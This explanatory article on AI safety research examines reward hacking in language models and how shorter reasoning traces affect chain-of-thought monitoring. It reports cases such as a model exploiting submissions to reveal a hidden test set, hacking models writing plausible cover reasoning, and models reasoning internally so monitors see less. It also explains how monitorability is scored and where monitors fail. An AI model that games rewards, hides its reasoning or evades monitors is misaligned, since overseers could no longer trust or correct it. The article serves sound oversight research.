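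Some hacks shorten the reasoning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to judge whether posts broke the company's rules, rewarding them for the right label. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model's output fell to nine tokens while its reward recovered to about its earlier level. A nine-token answer is efficient if users need only the label, but if they also need a sound explanation, restoring it will take more tokens.

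A hacked trace can also look normal. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on problems with planted loopholes, such as a mathematics question whose ID number was the answer. Truncation probing showed that the hacking models could earn the reward after only a small part of the trace, but they went on to write plausible working, and trace length didn't reveal the hack. Training such a model to work honestly might leave its token count unchanged, since it would use the working to reach the answer. In one coding experiment, however, the smallest model skipped its trace, so honest work there would need more tokens.

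Looking for a shortcut can also use many tokens. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organization METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 often wrote out from memory what it took to be a project's original fix and later abandoned it. A model trained not to try such shortcuts would save those tokens.

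### The closest before-and-after comparisons

Two experiments compare token use with and without a reward hack, but both used rewards meant to save tokens. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) trains hybrid models, which can reason first or answer directly. Under a simple reward, the models learned to put their reasoning inside responses that counted as direct answers. Those responses grew much longer during training, and the hack prevented a lasting fall in token use on AIME problems. A reward designed to block the hack made it rare.

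*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) trained a small distilled model with a length reward, given either for all answers or only for correct ones. Rewarding short wrong answers weakened the pressure to shorten correct ones, and outputs became longer. Restricting the reward to correct answers improved accuracy and made outputs shorter. Closing a loophole in a length reward should save tokens, so these results don't show what happens when a model stops gaming a test of its work.

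Comparing successive models can show only a correlation between cheating and token use. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, uses far fewer tokens. Even if Astra also cheated less, OpenAI's direct training for brevity could explain the lower token use.

Developers already have the tools to run the missing experiment, which would measure how penalizing reward hacking affects compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with cleaned project histories, a separate environment for testing its solutions, and a judge that looked for reward hacking. Successful hacks received no reward. A developer could train a second copy on the same problems without that penalty and compare how many tokens each copy uses per problem it genuinely solves.

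## What shorter reasoning does to oversight

Developers can use a model's reasoning trace to check its behavior as well as to get an answer. A person, or more often another language model, reads the trace for signs that the model is cheating on a test or telling the user what they want to hear. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI already does this to detect reward hacking in its reasoning models and internal agents. A trace half as long takes about half the compute to generate, but it may give the monitor less information. Comparing compute use at matched accuracy does not measure that loss.

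Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chance to read a model's reasoning may be fragile. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect that chance, and acknowledged that monitors already miss some misbehaviour.

### Faithful traces and readable ones

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A reasoning trace is monitorable only if it contains the relevant information and the monitor can understand it. A trace that leaves out this information isn't faithful to the model's actual reasoning, and one that includes it in a form the monitor can't follow isn't legible.

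A trace can be readable without being faithful. Suppose a model chooses a diagnosis because the user mentioned that most colleagues favour it, then writes a clear clinical argument for it. A reader can follow every step of the argument without learning why the model chose that diagnosis.

Monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness, however. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Any monitor that can do arithmetic can fill in the missing step. Training could therefore remove many obvious steps from a trace without making the model harder to oversee.

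### Scoring what a monitor can detect

The usual measure of monitorability is called g-mean². In its simplest form, it is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The first rate is the share of cases the monitor should flag that it does flag, and the second is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

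It isn't always clear which cases the monitor should flag. In many tests, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a hint that names a wrong option, and the monitor checks the trace for signs that the cue influenced the answer. But the model might have picked that option anyway. Suppose it picks that option in 20% of attempts without the cue and 60% with it. The cue then accounts for at least 40 of those 60 percentage points, so the monitor gets full credit if it flags two-thirds of the answers that match the cue. If it flags only half of them, its true positive rate is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. If it also leaves unflagged 90% of the cases it shouldn't flag, its score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

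The score includes only questions on which the cue seems to have had an effect, so chance can distort it. With a limited number of attempts, about half of all useless cues will appear to work. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to select questions and the rest to calculate the score. On OpenAI's own test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified to give a reliable score, and the apparent fall was mostly noise.

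### Longer traces and the monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some use cues. Others give the model a problem with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model's code games its tests. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the trace than with only the model's actions and answers. But monitorability was weak in places, and very low on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect sycophancy.

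Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Some tokens that don't improve the answer may therefore still help a monitor, but measures of overthinking count them as waste.

OpenAI also pretrained models of different sizes, with compute that varied by two orders of magnitude. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks and compared them at matched capability. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort could roughly match the capability of a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra inference compute this requires a monitorability tax.

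An example with invented numbers shows how the tax works, using Erdil's rule of two operations per parameter per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low effort | 100 billion | 1,000 | 200 trillion |
| Small, high effort | 20 billion | 10,000 | 400 trillion |

The small model writes ten times as many tokens, but each token takes a fifth as much compute. Total compute therefore doubles, which is a tax of 100%.

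OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability at equal compute. A developer willing to use 400 trillion operations could instead run the large model for 2,000 tokens. If that model got 83% of problems right and the small one 80%, the tax would be three percentage points. OpenAI describes this loss as small, but it trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. Its capability tests also covered the same fields as the training (mathematics, science and coding), and the comparison doesn't account for how long users wait for the longer trace.

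Follow-up questions may be a less compute-intensive way to improve monitorability. After the model answers, the developer asks a question such as whether it relied on a hint, and the monitor reads the model's reasoning about that question. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this helped most at low reasoning effort, and it helped less if the monitor saw only the follow-up answer. If shorter traces save 5,000 tokens per response and a follow-up uses 1,000, questioning one response in 20 adds an average of only 50 tokens per response, plus the compute needed to reread the conversation. The developer must still decide which responses to question, and a random sample would miss most isolated incidents.

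Shorter traces also take less compute to monitor. At GPT-6 Astra's listed prices, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. A developer could use some of the saved compute to let the monitor reason for longer, which OpenAI found improves detection, especially if the monitor can see the trace.

### What length training does to faithfulness

Training a model to be brief could affect its reasoning traces differently from lowering its effort setting. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained separate copies of each model on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, each with one of three methods: ThinkPrune's hard cap, L1's length target or Moonshot's group length penalty. They tested the L1 copies with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens,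 for 15 combinations of model and setting in total.

To measure faithfulness, they had other language models predict how a model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered. For example, the second question might describe the same patient with a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The predictors worked first without the trace from the original question and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

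score = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

For the untrained Olmo model, the predictors were right 64.18% of the time without the trace and 77.92% with it. The score is 13.74 / 35.82, or 38.4%.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
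| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but shorter traces were not always less faithful. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% with almost no change in the faithfulness score, and the group penalty shortened them by 65% while the score rose. With L1, two of the three models scored lowest at the longest target.

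Most of the loss came from inconsistent answers. Before training, Olmo predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. If a model might answer differently each time, even a complete explanation of one answer helps little in predicting the next.

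These results can't show how much of the inconsistency the length rewards caused. Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't report any copies trained on the same problems with a correctness-only reward, and further training on competition mathematics might itself have made the models less consistent about patients. The 15 combinations also come from only nine trained copies, because each L1 copy appears three times with different targets.

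### Where monitorability held and where it fell

Monitorability declined less than faithfulness as reasoning got shorter. In one test, a model helped a user make a decision after seeing evidence of the user's views, and a monitor judged whether those views had influenced the model's answer. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model on g-mean², the measure of monitorability, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarizing the user's views, which takes only a sentence.

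The second test used 150 medical exam questions with an added sentence that favoured a wrong option, for example by claiming that most colleagues would choose it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer the cue favoured, the monitor classified 40% of its responses as ignoring the cue, compared with 6% before training.

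The size of the drop depended more on how much the traces had shrunk than on their final length. With the 512-token target, Olmo wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose one minimum trace length that is safe for every model.

Training also made some models easier to mislead. The group penalty raised the effect of one medical cue on Olmo from 25 to 39 percentage points. A monitorability score doesn't capture this change because it measures whether a monitor can detect the cue's influence, not how strong it is.

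Earlier results on length penalties also disagree. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that the penalties reduced it in toy tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments don't cover agents working on long tasks, where oversight matters most. In preliminary tests, even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough for a useful measurement.

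Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in a model whose traces compression had made less monitorable. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't train the model against any particular monitor. This stage is a form of alignment training, and its effect on compute would depend on how much longer the traces became.

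### When ordinary reinforcement learning helps

A model can also become easier to monitor without being rewarded for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Within 300 training steps, average g-mean² rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. These gains are somewhat inflated because they use the highest score reached in that period. Over the next 500 steps, scores mostly levelled off, changing by −0.04 to +0.09. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in two of its large training runs, where monitorability rose early and then changed little.

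The gains in monitorability depended heavily on the training data. Instruction-following tasks produced the largest early gain and science questions the smallest. Better performance didn't reliably come with better monitorability, so greater capability alone doesn't explain the gains.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. The second explanation is a reason for caution because they put most of their cues in the prompt. A model that pays more attention to the prompt may mention a cue more often even if its answer depends no more on its written reasoning.

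They also trained the DeepSeek model on mathematics with three different limits on response length:

| Limit during training (tokens) | Average g-mean² |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 | 0.29 |

This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, but OpenAI varied how long models reasoned during use, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the length limit during training. They suggest that a higher limit encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning that is harder to follow. If so, capping length during training could both save tokens and help oversight. ThinkPrune's results are consistent with this, since its hard cap reduced faithfulness in only one of three models. The evidence for a benefit is thin because it comes from one small model, which also performed slightly better with the longer limits.

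### Reasoning without writing it down

A trace can also become shorter because the model does more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written trace when their base models are better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

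凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

Astra also uses far fewer tokens than its predecessor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models.

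A model can save compute by reasoning without writing the steps down, because that reasoning happens during the passes that generate each token anyway. At matched accuracy, a model that writes fewer tokens is more efficient, whether training removed useless repetition or the model stopped writing down steps it still performs. A monitor loses little information in the first case but may lose a great deal in the second. Astra's token counts alone can't show how much of its saving came from each.
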